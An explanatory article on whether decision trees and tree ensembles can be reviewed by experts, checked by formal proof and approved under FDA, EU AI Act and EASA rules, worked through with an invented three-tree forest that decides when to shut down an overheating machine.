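# Tree Ensembles in Safety-Critical Decisions: Expert Review, Rule Extraction and Formal Verification

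## Decision trees, forests and the claim that they can be checked

A decision tree is a machine-learning model that classifies a case by a short sequence of tests, starting at the top of the tree, called the root. Each test compares one measured quantity, called a feature, with a fixed threshold, and the result determines whether to go left or right. The sequence ends at a leaf, which holds the answer. A doctor or a plant engineer can follow these steps without knowing any statistics.

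This matters most for safety-critical decisions, where an error can kill, injure or cause serious damage. Examples are whether to shut down an overheating machine and whether to send a patient home. People who have to approve a model for such decisions often prefer a tree to a neural network, because they can read the tree and judge whether it makes sense. But the tree models that predict best are usually ensembles, which combine the outputs of hundreds of trees into one answer, and the argument for a single tree may not apply to them.

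### How a tree grows

A learning algorithm builds the tree from past cases whose correct class is known. It starts with all the cases in one group and looks for the single test that best separates the classes. It then repeats this within each of the two new groups until the groups contain only one class or are too small, or the tree reaches a depth limit.

Choosing the best split requires a measure, and a common one is Gini impurity. This is the chance of mislabelling a case drawn at random from a group if its label is also drawn at random, in proportion to the classes in that group. For two classes with shares p and 1 − p, it equals 1 − p² − (1 − p)². It is 0 for a group with only one class and 0.5 for an even mixture of two.

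Suppose an engineer has ten records of a machine, four of which ended in a breakdown. The impurity of the whole group is 1 − 0.16 − 0.36 = 0.48. The test "temperature above 85" splits the records into a group of four with three breakdowns and a group of six with one. Their impurities are 0.375 and 0.278, which average 0.317 when weighted by size. The test "vibration above 5" gives two groups of five, one with three breakdowns and the other with one. Their impurities are 0.48 and 0.32, which average 0.40. The temperature test reduces impurity more, so the algorithm uses it first.

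The procedure is greedy, meaning that it chooses the best next split and never revisits earlier ones. Miteloudis and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) point out in *An Overview of Recent Interpretability and Explainability Approaches for Tree-Based Ensembles* that the first few splits therefore shape everything below them, and that a small change in the data can alter a split near the root and produce a quite different tree that predicts about as well. So an expert who approves a tree has approved one of several that nearly the same records could have produced.

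Each path from the root of a decision tree to a leaf is a rule. If a case meets all the conditions along the path, the tree assigns it the class at that leaf. Every possible input satisfies exactly one rule, so rewriting the tree as a list of rules does not change its answers.

### Forests and boosted trees

Single trees tend to do badly on complicated or noisy data. The two standard remedies both use many trees, but they combine them differently.

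A random forest trains each tree on its own random sample of the records. The sample is as large as the original set but drawn with replacement, so some records appear more than once and others not at all. At each split, the algorithm considers only a small random subset of the features. The trees therefore differ, and their errors partly cancel when the forest chooses the class with the most votes. Leo Breiman, who gave the method its standard form in 2001, rated it highly for prediction and very poorly for interpretability. Some software averages the trees' class probabilities instead of counting votes, which can change the result. If three trees put the probability of a breakdown at 0.51, 0.51 and 0, the vote is two to one for a breakdown, but the average is only 0.34. Proving something about a forest therefore requires knowing which method the software uses.

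Boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, described a widely used version and reported that 17 of the 29 winning solutions published by the competition site Kaggle in 2015 used it. Each leaf holds a number instead of a class. To classify a case, the program finds the leaf the case reaches in each tree, adds up the numbers and compares the total with a cut-off.

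To score a leaf, the algorithm first computes two numbers for each training case in it. The first, g, is the slope of the error as the current prediction rises, and the second, h, is the rate at which that slope changes. If G and H are the sums of g and h over the leaf's cases, the best score is −G/(H + λ), where λ is a constant that pulls scores towards zero. When the error measure is half the squared difference, g is the prediction minus the true value and h is 1. Suppose a leaf holds three cases with true values 1, 1 and 0, and the trees so far predict 0.4 for each. The values of g are −0.6, −0.6 and 0.4, so G is −0.8 and H is 3. With λ = 1, the leaf's score is 0.8/4 = 0.2. The algorithm then multiplies the score by a shrinkage factor, say 0.3, to leave more of the correction to later trees, so the prediction for these cases moves from 0.4 to 0.46.

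Boosting also chooses its splits greedily. To score a candidate split, it adds up G²/(H + λ) for the two new groups, subtracts the value for the original group, halves the result, and then subtracts a fixed penalty for the extra leaf. Chen and Guestrin liken this score to impurity.

A path in a boosted tree is still an if-then statement, but its conclusion is now an instruction such as "add 0.06 to the total". An expert who can judge whether a hot, shaking machine should stop will find it much harder to judge whether 0.06 is the right amount to add, especially in the two-hundredth tree, which is fitted only to correct the errors of the previous 199.

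### Three trees for one machine

The running example is an invented forest of three trees that vote on whether to trip a machine (shut it down automatically) based on its temperature T and vibration v. The forest's output is the decision that at least two trees vote for.

Tree A tests temperature first and returns trip if T is above 90. Otherwise it tests vibration and returns trip if v is above 7 and run if not. Tree B tests vibration first and returns run if v is 5 or less. Otherwise it tests temperature and returns trip if T is above 80 and run if not. Tree C tests only temperature and returns trip if T is above 85 and run if not. The three trees have eight leaves in total, which give eight rules.

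| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | T above 90 | trip |
| A2 | T at most 90 and v above 7 | trip |
| A3 | T at most 90 and v at most 7 | run |
| B1 | v at most 5 | run |
| B2 | v above 5 and T at most 80 | run |
| B3 | v above 5 and T above 80 | trip |
| C1 | T above 85 | trip |
| C2 | T at most 85 | run |

For a machine at T = 88 and v = 6, rule A3 applies in the first tree, B3 in the second and C1 in the third. The vote is two to one for a trip, so the machine stops.

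When T = 70 and v = 9, rule A2 votes to trip, but B2 and C2 vote to run, so the machine keeps running. An engineer who read only rule A2 would expect a shutdown.

### The claim and where it came from

The case for trees is strongest when a single tree is compared with a neural network. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, and an individual weight usually corresponds to nothing an engineer has a name for. Every number in a tree of the kind above is a threshold on a measured quantity. An engineer who knows that the bearing grease breaks down at 95 degrees can judge whether a threshold of 90 leaves enough margin. An expert can also find an absurd test and have it removed. Because the leaves cover every input, the expert can see what the tree will do in conditions absent from the training data. The rules are also the model itself, while an explanation of a neural network is usually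 a second, simpler description that may be wrong.

This argument comes partly from industrial work on safety. *Interpretable Ensembles of Local Models for Safety-Related Applications* (Nusser, Otte and Hauptmann, 2008) describes work at Siemens on classifiers for uses where nobody can undo a wrong decision. A central concern was extrapolation. The paper shows a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a curved boundary between two classes, that performed acceptably on the available data but whose answer changed arbitrarily in a region with no data. This is visible on a plot when there are two features, but nobody would notice it with thirty.

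Nusser and his co-authors' remedy was an ensemble of submodels that each use only two or three features, so that an expert can plot and inspect every one. The designer names a preferred class, and no submodel may misclassify a training point from that class. If any submodel predicts the other class, so does the ensemble. On an artificial set of 250 points, the first submodel missed 53 of the 150 points in the other class, and adding a second reduced the misses to four. When they swapped the preferred class, two-feature submodels could not solve the problem, and they had to use a small neural network to construct an extra feature. They reported a successful deployment of the approach in automotive safety electronics.

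These submodels were support vector machines, not trees, and they were joined by "or". The ensemble flags whatever any one of them flags, so a positive rule that an expert has approved in one submodel holds for the entire model. Majority voting does not guarantee this. If the three trip trees had been joined by "or", the machine would have stopped at T = 70 and v = 9.

In a 2009 thesis, Nusser wrote that safety-related fields need "transparent solutions that can be validated by domain experts" and distrust neural networks, however accurate, because nobody can feasibly prove that they perform well on all possible inputs. Nusser counted decision trees among the methods that people can interpret well, but conceded that these methods usually predict less well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, quoted the thesis at length in *Transparency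 in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) and presented this view as a common one. MIRI then asked how transparency changes with scale, since a system of 200 rules may be easy to inspect but one of 100,000 may not be.

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, based the argument on safety engineering, which distinguishes removing a hazard from controlling it and calls removal inherently safe design. The standard example is an airship without hydrogen. Varshney proposed that requiring interpretable models is a counterpart in machine learning, because a person who can read a model can find and remove quirks it learned from its data. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, added that explaining a complex model afterwards does not count as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule that produces the decisions.

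Both papers, however, give extreme gradient boosting, which is an ensemble of trees, and deep neural networks as examples of models too complex for people to foresee how they will behave when conditions change. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) likewise lists random forests and boosted trees with neural networks as black boxes that can be dangerous in medicine. So several of the people who argued for readable models on safety grounds did not consider forests readable.

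More recently, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that sparse decision trees already count as strong candidates in many applications because domain experts can easily validate them. Their comparison of interpretable methods includes two kinds of single tree but no random forest.

### Three senses of "can be checked"

People disagree partly because "checked" can mean at least three things: a person can follow the whole model, a person can follow each part of it, or a computer can prove properties of it.

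*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model and work through every calculation in reasonable time. For a tree, Lipton noted, this could refer to the size of the whole tree or to the length of the path followed for one input, and the size can grow much faster than the path. A tree with ten levels of tests may have 1,024 leaves, yet any single decision takes only ten tests. A reviewer can retrace that decision but will not be able to keep the whole tree in mind. A forest of 500 such trees has about half a million leaves and uses 5,000 tests per decision, so even retracing one decision requires a computer. Lipton concluded that trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

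An easier standard, which Lipton called decomposability, is that a person can follow each part of the model. A node in a tree can correspond to a plain description such as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Whether it does depends on the features as much as on the model. If a node tests an engineered score that combines forty measurements, the threshold means nothing to a clinician, and the tree loses its advantage over a network.

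In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 works, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) held that a small single tree can meet every standard of transparency, but that combining trees loses "every transparent property". Their summary table marks tree ensembles, like multi-layer neural networks, as failing every one of these standards.

This is surely right about following the whole model, but it seems too sweeping about the parts. Rule B3 is as easy to read inside the trip forest as it would be alone, and Miteloudis and Hatzilygeroudis accept that the individual trees of a forest stay readable while their collective behaviour becomes opaque. In a forest, however, a rule being sensible no longer implies that the model will act on it.

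The verdict is weakest on proof by computer. Lipton's remaining notion, algorithmic transparency, concerned the training procedure, for instance whether it always converges to a single solution. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues shifted it towards the finished model and required that mathematical analysis be able to explore that model fully. It is hard to see why a forest should fail this requirement in principle. The trip forest has three temperature thresholds (80, 85 and 90) and two vibration thresholds (5 and 7), which divide the plane of possible inputs into 4 × 3 = 12 cells. Every test gives the same result throughout a cell, and so does the forest, so a program that tries one point in each cell covers every possible input. In the three cells with T above 90, trees A and C both vote to trip, which proves that the machine stops above 90 whatever the vibration.

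In practice, an ensemble with twenty features and fifty thresholds on each has about 10³⁴ cells, too many for any program to check one by one, so a proof has to cover large numbers of them at once. Solvers can also prove some properties of neural networks, so having a proof method is not by itself a reason to prefer trees.

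## What safety rules ask to be shown about a model

A company that wants to use a learned classifier in a safety-critical role usually has to satisfy an outside assessor first. Assessors want particular people, such as a doctor or a pilot, to be able to understand the model's answers. They also want evidence that the model meets its requirements, whether or not anyone understands it. This evidence comes mainly from tests and proofs, while a readable model helps most with understanding.

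Regulators in US medicine, the EU generally and European aviation combine these demands differently, and none gives decision trees special status.

### US medicine: a clinician who can review the basis

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it helps to diagnose or treat patients, unless an exemption applies. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), a non-binding FDA guidance document, explains how the agency interprets this exemption.

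The software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images, signals or streams of readings such as a heart trace. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as a single blood test result. It must support a clinician's judgement, not replace it. It must let the clinician independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

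To allow such a review, FDA recommends that developers state the intended use, users and patients, and the inputs, including how to obtain them and how good they must be. Developers should also describe in plain language the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. For each patient, the output should show the relevant facts and flag any that are missing or unexpected. FDA adds that clinicians benefit from seeing how the logic was applied to their patient, but warns against overloading them with information.

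A clinician has to understand the software's individual recommendation and know how far to trust its source, but doesn't have to understand the whole model. The FDA gives "AI/ML techniques" as one example of how a developer might summarise the method, and the agency's recommendations to developers apply however complex the software is.

Urgent decisions, however, fall outside the exemption. FDA does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision allows independent review, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for it. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which grows under time pressure. For example, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same tool predicts an event in the next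 24 hours, FDA will regulate it. The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that FDA has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

This complicates the argument for trees. A doctor could read a tree with four tests in a few seconds, but the guidance makes no exception for models that are quick to read. The FDA would probably treat such a tree for an emergency room as a device, just as it would a neural network.

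### The EU AI Act: deployers, overseers and affected people

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies across most industries and places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider (usually the developer) to make such a system transparent enough that the deployer (the organisation using it) can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system in operation must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it behaves oddly, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it.

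Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers the uses listed in Annex III, including the triage of emergency patients, except critical infrastructure such as power and water supply.

Other articles require evidence that a good explanation of the model cannot provide. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and Article 9 requires testing against measures and thresholds that the provider has set in advance.

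As of December 2026, most of these duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Article 86 probably has little effect before December 2027. The postponement does not mention it, but the article covers only high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed the rules for classifying those.

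The 2026 regulation also redefines a "safety component" to include any component intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which covers the trip example's model for shutting down an overheating machine. Software meant only to improve performance or convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger people or property. At the same time, the European Union took machinery out of the direct scope of the high-risk requirements. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The maker of the trip forest therefore knows roughly what it will have to show, but the final wording is not yet available.

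### Aviation: learning assurance and explainability

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is drafting aviation's counterpart to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. In November 2025 it published its first proposal, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments and that a second proposal, applying the general framework to particular areas of aviation, was still to come.

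In the meantime, the fullest account of EASA's thinking is in its concept papers. The second issue, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them. A proposed third issue, released in June 2026 and open for comment until August, adds further techniques and systems with more autonomy (EASA, 2026).

In the second issue, EASA distinguishes learning assurance from explainability. Learning assurance is the planned, systematic work of showing, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the resulting component meets its requirements, generalizes to new data and is robust. Explainability is the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how the application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing.

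The explanation needed depends on who receives it. Developers, certification authorities and accident investigators want a very detailed view of the model's inner workings so they can find its boundaries, biases and the regions where it performs badly. Pilots and air traffic controllers need an explanation that fits the task at hand, and EASA notes that details useful to a developer may mean nothing to them.

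EASA also provides for cases where nobody can open the "black box" far enough. The applicant must then deal with the remaining risk another way, which for the trip forest could be a separate thermostat that cuts the power regardless of how the trees vote.

EASA also limits, for now, how critical a machine-learning component can be. Aviation assigns each piece of software or hardware an assurance level based on how severe the consequences of its failure could be, with A for catastrophic and B for hazardous. For models trained on labelled examples, EASA will at first accept only applications whose machine-learning parts contain no items at level A or B, because it does not yet have agreed ways to show compliance with some of the harder objectives. The limit covers data-driven models in general, so it seems EASA would initially refuse even an easily read learned tree with three leaves if its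 failure could bring down an aircraft.

### What a tree, a forest and a rule set would have to supply

The table shows how these demands apply to three models that might do the same job. The entries are inferences, since none of the regulators has published a list for tree models.

| Demand | Single tree | Forest of 500 trees | Extracted rule set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinician can review the basis of one recommendation (FDA) | The path for this patient, with each value beside its threshold | A short reason for this patient, since 500 paths would overload the reader | The rules that applied to this patient |
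| An overseer can interpret outputs and knows the system's limits (AI Act) | The tree, its error rates and the cases it handles badly | Error rates, weak regions and what a narrow vote means | The rules, their error rates and what happens when rules conflict |
| Engineers and certifiers can examine the inner workings (EASA) | The tree | All the trees, with software that analyses them together | The rules and a record of how they were extracted |
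| The model meets its requirements (AI Act, EASA) | A check of every leaf, plus tests on new data | A computer proof or very extensive testing, plus tests on new data | A check of how the rules combine, plus tests on new data |

The hardest requirement for a forest's developer is showing a clinician how the logic was applied to one patient, because the developer must condense 500 paths into a short, accurate explanation. Describing the method, the data and the validation studies is as easy as it is for a single tree.

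The entries for the rule set depend on whether the rules make the decisions or only describe a forest that makes them. If the rules replace the forest, the developer has to test the rules themselves, because the forest's results apply to them only if the conversion was exact. If the forest still makes the decisions, it needs all the evidence in its own column, and the rules are a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it. If the surrogate matches the forest on 97% of cases and the system makes 10,000 decisions a year, about 300 of those decisions would come with an explanation for the opposite answer. EASA's definition requires explanations to be reliable, and a surrogate probably can't meet that requirement unless its developer has at least measured how often it disagrees with the forest.

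All three models need tests on new data, because an expert can find every rule in a tree sensible without knowing that the training records came from one unusual hospital. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that the behaviour of a machine-learning model cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it. The same should be true of rules extracted from a forest, because training set their thresholds, even though they may look like rules an engineer wrote by hand.

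The EU's administrative categories give trees no advantage either. The EU has introduced codes for the types of AI that an outside assessment body is competent to judge, including one for symbolic AI and expert systems and another for machine learning on structured data. A forest and a neural network trained on the same table of measurements would both fall under the machine learning code.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

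Engineers in fields such as nuclear power, railways and defence often present their evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. They break the main claim into smaller claims and support each one with evidence. They also state their assumptions so that an assessor can challenge them.

Suppose the bearing grease in the trip example breaks down at 95 degrees, and the main claim is that the machine always stops before its temperature gets that high. The engineer could support it with three smaller claims:

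- The sensor reads at most 2 degrees too low. The evidence is a set of calibration records.
- The forest votes to trip at every reading above 90. The evidence is the earlier proof by cells.
- The temperature rises by at most 1 degree after the trip signal. The evidence is a series of shutdown trials.

Once the true temperature passes 92, the reading must be above 90, so the forest trips the machine. The temperature then peaks at no more than 93, which leaves a margin of 2 degrees.

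The sensor claim is essential because the proof covers sensor readings, not true temperatures. At a true temperature of 91 and a vibration of 4, the sensor might show 89. Only tree C would then vote to trip, and the machine would keep running. This is acceptable because the grease lasts until 95, but it would not be if the grease failed at 91.

This argument works even if nobody understands the forest. "The model is transparent" would be useless as one of the smaller claims, because nothing about the temperature follows from it. The engineer would have to claim something about what people do with the transparency, for example that reviewers read every rule and would have noticed a dangerous one, or that an operator who sees the reasons for a decision will catch a wrong decision in time. Both are claims about human performance and need their own evidence, such as a trial in which reviewers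 look for planted faults. FDA similarly says that developers may need usability testing to find out whether clinicians can review a recommendation.

### Proved properties as evidence

In *Formal Reasoning about Input-Output Relations of Tree Ensembles*, John Törnblom, who works at the Swedish aerospace company Saab, argues that formal methods for tree ensembles can meet two separate needs. Safety-critical products need convincing arguments that their learned components behave correctly. Operators of some decision-support systems, such as those for medical diagnosis and flight management, also need explanations of individual decisions.

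Törnblom developed the safety argument with Simin Nadjm-Tehrani. It starts from the difficulty organisations have in arguing convincingly that a system is safe when its software includes machine learning. Some safety requirements for a whole system can be traced to a condition on which outputs a single component may give for which inputs. If a program proves that the trained ensemble meets this condition for every input in the range, the proof can serve as evidence in the safety argument. The second claim in the trip machine's safety case is an example.

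A proof has a clear advantage over testing here, because a test covers one input at a time. Törnblom reports that formal methods outperform point-by-point testing by several orders of magnitude when disturbances to an input can be expressed as ranges.

Tracing the requirement down to the component is easy for a machine that must stop above a certain temperature, but much harder for a model that decides whether to send a patient home. Nobody can define, in ranges of measured values, exactly which patients must stay, and a hospital that could would have little need for a learned model. EASA accepts that the behaviour of learned systems may be difficult to describe fully by passing requirements down from the system to its parts, as developers do with conventional software. Developers can usually write partial requirements, for example that a patient's estimated risk must not fall when one particular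 reading gets worse. Proving that a model meets these is worthwhile, but it leaves much of the model's behaviour unexamined.

Even where requirements are easy to write, a proof covers only the ones that somebody thought of. A forest that always voted to trip would satisfy the temperature requirement, so the safety case also needs evidence about false alarms. The actual trip forest lets the machine run at T = 70 and v = 9 without breaking any requirement about high temperatures. An engineer who reads rule A2, which votes to trip when vibration is above 7, may well realise that vibration needs a requirement too. Once the engineer writes one, a solver will immediately produce T = 70 and v = 9 as a counterexample. Reading the rules can therefore reveal missing requirements, which is perhaps the best reason to want readable rules even when proof is available.

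## How to review a single decision tree

The previous section ended with an engineer who reads a rule and realises that a requirement is missing. To get such results reliably, a reviewer needs a procedure. With a single tree this is manageable, because its leaves cover every possible input. The steps are:

1. Write each leaf as a rule.
2. Note how many training cases reached the leaf and how many of them it gets wrong.
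3. Mark the leaves with few cases.
4. Compare each threshold, and the direction of each test, with what experts know.
5. Look for input ranges that a rule covers but no training case does.
6. Retrain the tree on resampled data and see which tests survive.

### Working through tree A

Suppose tree A from the trip example is the whole model, and an engineer trained it on 400 invented records of machines that did or did not break down. This table shows the results of the first two steps, along with the ranges needed later.

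| Rule | Training cases | Wrong | Range of the training cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: T above 90, trip | 60 | 3 | T 92 to 104, v 1 to 6 |
| A2: T at most 90 and v above 7, trip | 6 | 0 | T 60 to 85, v 7.6 to 9 |
| A3: T at most 90 and v at most 7, run | 334 | 10 | T 20 to 88, v 0.5 to 6.4 |

The tree gets 13 of 400 cases wrong, or about 3%, but some errors are more serious than others. The three in A1 are healthy machines that the tree would stop. The ten in A3 are machines that the tree would have let run but that broke down, so the reviewer should pull out those ten records. If seven of them had a temperature above 80 and a vibration above 5, the tree probably lacks a rule for machines that are fairly hot and shaking, like rule B3 in the trip forest.

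Rule A2 made no errors, but it was tested on only six cases. A rule that is wrong 39% of the time would still get six cases in a row right about once in twenty tries. For a leaf with 60 cases and no errors, the same calculation gives an error rate of 5%. Both error rates are optimistic because the algorithm chose its splits to fit these same cases. It is better to run new cases through the tree and count the errors on those.

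The fourth step needs someone who knows the machine. The threshold of 90 degrees leaves a margin below the 95 degrees at which the grease breaks down. But many programs put a threshold halfway between two neighbouring training values, here 88 and 92. Any number between those would have fitted the records equally well. The engineer could lower the threshold to 88 for extra margin without changing the tree's answer on any training case.

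Experts cannot do this step when a feature has no plain meaning. *ReShap* (2026) describes trees that imitate game-playing neural networks. One of them starts by testing whether "F9", a number from inside another network, is at most 20.51, and no expert can tell whether that threshold is sensible.

Even with good features, a tree may have to express a simple relation awkwardly. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a boundary where two features are equal. A tree can only approximate this diagonal with a staircase of small rules, which according to the paper are as uninformative to a person as the weights of a neural network. When many leaves come from splits that alternate between the same two features, a reviewer can ask whether their difference or ratio should be a feature of its own. For example, the difference between a machine's temperature and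 the room's might replace a dozen leaves.

The reviewer should also look for neighbouring leaves with the same answer. A greedy algorithm keeps such a split if it separates the training cases even slightly, for example into groups where 70% and 90% of cases were breakdowns, although the tree returns "trip" for both. *SemTree* (2026) points out that a reviewer can merge these leaves without retraining or changing any prediction. The trees in that paper use plain-language questions that an automated judge answers. Reading one tree also showed that the answer "unknown" to one question had become the main sign that a rule was irrelevant to the case, which the designers had not planned. All 502 irrelevant test cases went down that branch.

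For the fifth step, it helps to write each leaf as a lower and an upper bound on every feature, as *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (2026) does, and to compare these bounds with the ranges in the table. Rule A1 has no bounds on vibration, but none of its training cases had a vibration above 6. The tree's answer for a machine that is both very hot and vibrating violently is therefore an extrapolation, though a reassuring one.

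Rule A3 is more worrying because it has no lower bound on temperature, and a disconnected sensor might read 0. The tree would then return "run" for any machine with modest vibration, however hot it was. No record contains this fault, so no test on similar records would reveal it. Checking the range of each feature separately can also miss gaps in the data, since the records may include cold machines and shaking machines but none that are both.

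In the last step, the engineer draws 400 records at random with replacement, trains a new tree, and repeats this perhaps a hundred times. For each test in the original tree, the engineer counts how often a similar test reappears and how far its threshold moves. The split on vibration depends on the six cases in A2. About one resample in seven will contain three or fewer draws from that group, and the algorithm may then leave out the split. The COVID-19 tree in the next section is a real example of this instability.

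A split that disappears in half the resamples needs more data or an independent justification. But even a split that appears in every resample can still be wrong, because resampling doesn't reveal errors shared by all the data. If every record came from a workshop with a faulty thermometer, the same wrong threshold would appear each time.

### Conditions that do not affect the answer

At T = 70 and v = 8, tree A follows the path "T at most 90 and v above 7" and returns trip. Vibration above 7 is enough to cause a trip at any temperature, because the tree also returns trip whenever T is above 90 (rule A1). The path includes a condition on temperature only because the tree happens to test temperature first. An engineer checking the direction of each condition would stop at this path, because it seems to count a low temperature as a reason to shut down.

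Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) studied this problem in *On Explaining Decision Trees* by comparing each path with a sufficient reason. This is a set of feature values that fixes the answer whatever the other features are and from which nothing can be dropped. A path is redundant if it contains more than a sufficient reason. One of their first examples has the same shape as tree A. Tree B has the same flaw in rule B2, which is "v above 5 and T at most 80, run", although T at most 80 is enough.

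A better learning algorithm cannot always avoid this redundancy. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022), a longer journal paper by the same researchers, proves this with a simple function. Suppose a machine has ten alarms and must stop if any of them is on. Whichever alarm the tree tests first, "on" leads straight to a stop, and "off" leaves the same problem with nine alarms. The tree therefore has to test the alarms one by one, and its longest path to a stop is "nine alarms off, the tenth on", where only the last condition matters. With m alarms, the longest path has m conditions where one would do, whatever the order of the tests.

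They also prove that a tree is free of redundancy only if every path is already a sufficient reason. Very few functions allow such a tree, and they think one is very unlikely to occur in practice.

Their measurements support this. They trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs, ITI and the commercial tool Interpretable AI, which they limited to six levels of tests. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees were redundant, against 46.9% for ITI. The share varied widely between trees. In a tree for rating cars, 86% of the 22 paths were redundant, while in a tree for recognising handwritten digits, none of the 61 were. Paths in deep trees can be much longer than necessary. One path in a tree for thyroid data had a length of 40, although five or six features were enough to determine the answer.

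Even small trees can have redundant paths. Izza and colleagues checked 24 example trees from textbooks and the research literature, and every one had at least one redundant path. In one medical tree, 13 of the 20 paths were redundant. In "optimal sparse" trees, which special algorithms keep as small as they can without losing accuracy, 55% to 75% of the paths were redundant.

Redundant features are easy to remove from a path. A program takes one feature at a time, lets it have any value, and searches the tree for a leaf that gives a different answer and is still reachable under the remaining conditions. It removes the feature if there is no such leaf and keeps it otherwise.

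For rule A2, the program first removes the temperature condition and keeps the condition that vibration (v) is above 7. Inputs that meet this condition can reach A1 and A2, which both return "trip", but not A3, so the program leaves the temperature condition out. It then removes the vibration condition too. Inputs can now reach A3, which returns "run", so the program restores the vibration condition. The resulting rule is "if v is above 7, trip".

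The method runs in polynomial time, at most proportional to the size of the tree times the number of features, so it stays fast on large trees. In the experiments, trees from Interpretable AI took about 70 seconds to train, and the method processed a whole tree in 0.06 seconds on average. It does not always find the shortest possible reason, which is a much harder problem in general (NP-hard). It also keeps or drops each feature as a whole, so if a path bounds the temperature from both sides, it keeps both bounds even when only one is needed.

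A person may want several reasons for the same answer. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (Takemura, Otani and Inoue, 2026) states the problem as logical rules and uses a general-purpose solver to find the reasons. This makes it easier to list all of them or to prefer some features over others. The idea of a sufficient reason also applies to ensembles, but finding one takes much more computation.

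Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means giving short explanations. This seems right about raw paths but too harsh on trees, since a program can remove the redundant conditions in a fraction of a second. Redundant conditions also never make the tree's answer wrong, but a reader may argue about a temperature condition that has no effect or, in their medical example, be distracted from the symptoms that matter.

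A reviewer should keep both versions of each rule, because the shortened one applies to more cases. For example, "v above 7, trip" also applies to machines above 90 degrees, but the table shows that the engineer has no record of a machine that hot with v above 7. The six cases behind A2 support only the original rule.

### How large a tree people can read

The best evidence on tree size comes from Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* They put 98 questions to 69 data-mining experts, students and other computing specialists, 52 of whom completed the survey. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into familiar classes such as birds and fish. Four kinds of question had a right answer.

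| Task | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal with the tree | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain which features would have to change for a different class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a given statement | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Discover an unusual property of a class | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

People took longer to use larger trees and found them harder, at least when the question was not trivial. The number of leaves had a correlation of 0.97 with their ratings of difficulty. For answering a particular question, the depth of the leaf involved mattered more than the size of the tree. Neither leaf depth nor tree size had a statistically significant effect on how many answers were right. Within this range of sizes, accuracy depended far more on the kind of task than on the tree.

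Experts and students were equally good at checking statements, but experts answered more of the explanation questions correctly (96% against 83%) and more of the discovery questions (89% against 64%). Testing a review procedure on students could therefore be misleading about how well experts would do.

Other studies also found that larger models take longer to use. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) reports a survey in which 70 undergraduates made predictions using rule models from five methods. They took less than half as long with the most compact models as with the models from two older methods. But *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, a 2018 review, describes the evidence on size as limited and conflicting. It cites a study of 100 students in which larger models did not reduce understanding and may even have improved it, and a 1993 case in which medical experts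 rejected a tree's rules because they were too short. An expert who expects a diagnosis to rest on six findings may not trust a rule that uses two, even if the model needs no more.

No format is clearly best either. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) tested the three formats on business students who had never used any of them. The students classified cases, checked statements and judged whether two models were equivalent. Piltaver and colleagues report that the results favoured decision tables in which exactly one row applies to each case. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) mentions one study in which trees worked better than a hierarchical table for simulating investment decisions, and another in which structured text worked better than both trees and tables for finding the conditions that match a case.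 It probably makes sense to give reviewers both a list of rules for judging each leaf and a drawing of the tree for tracing decisions.

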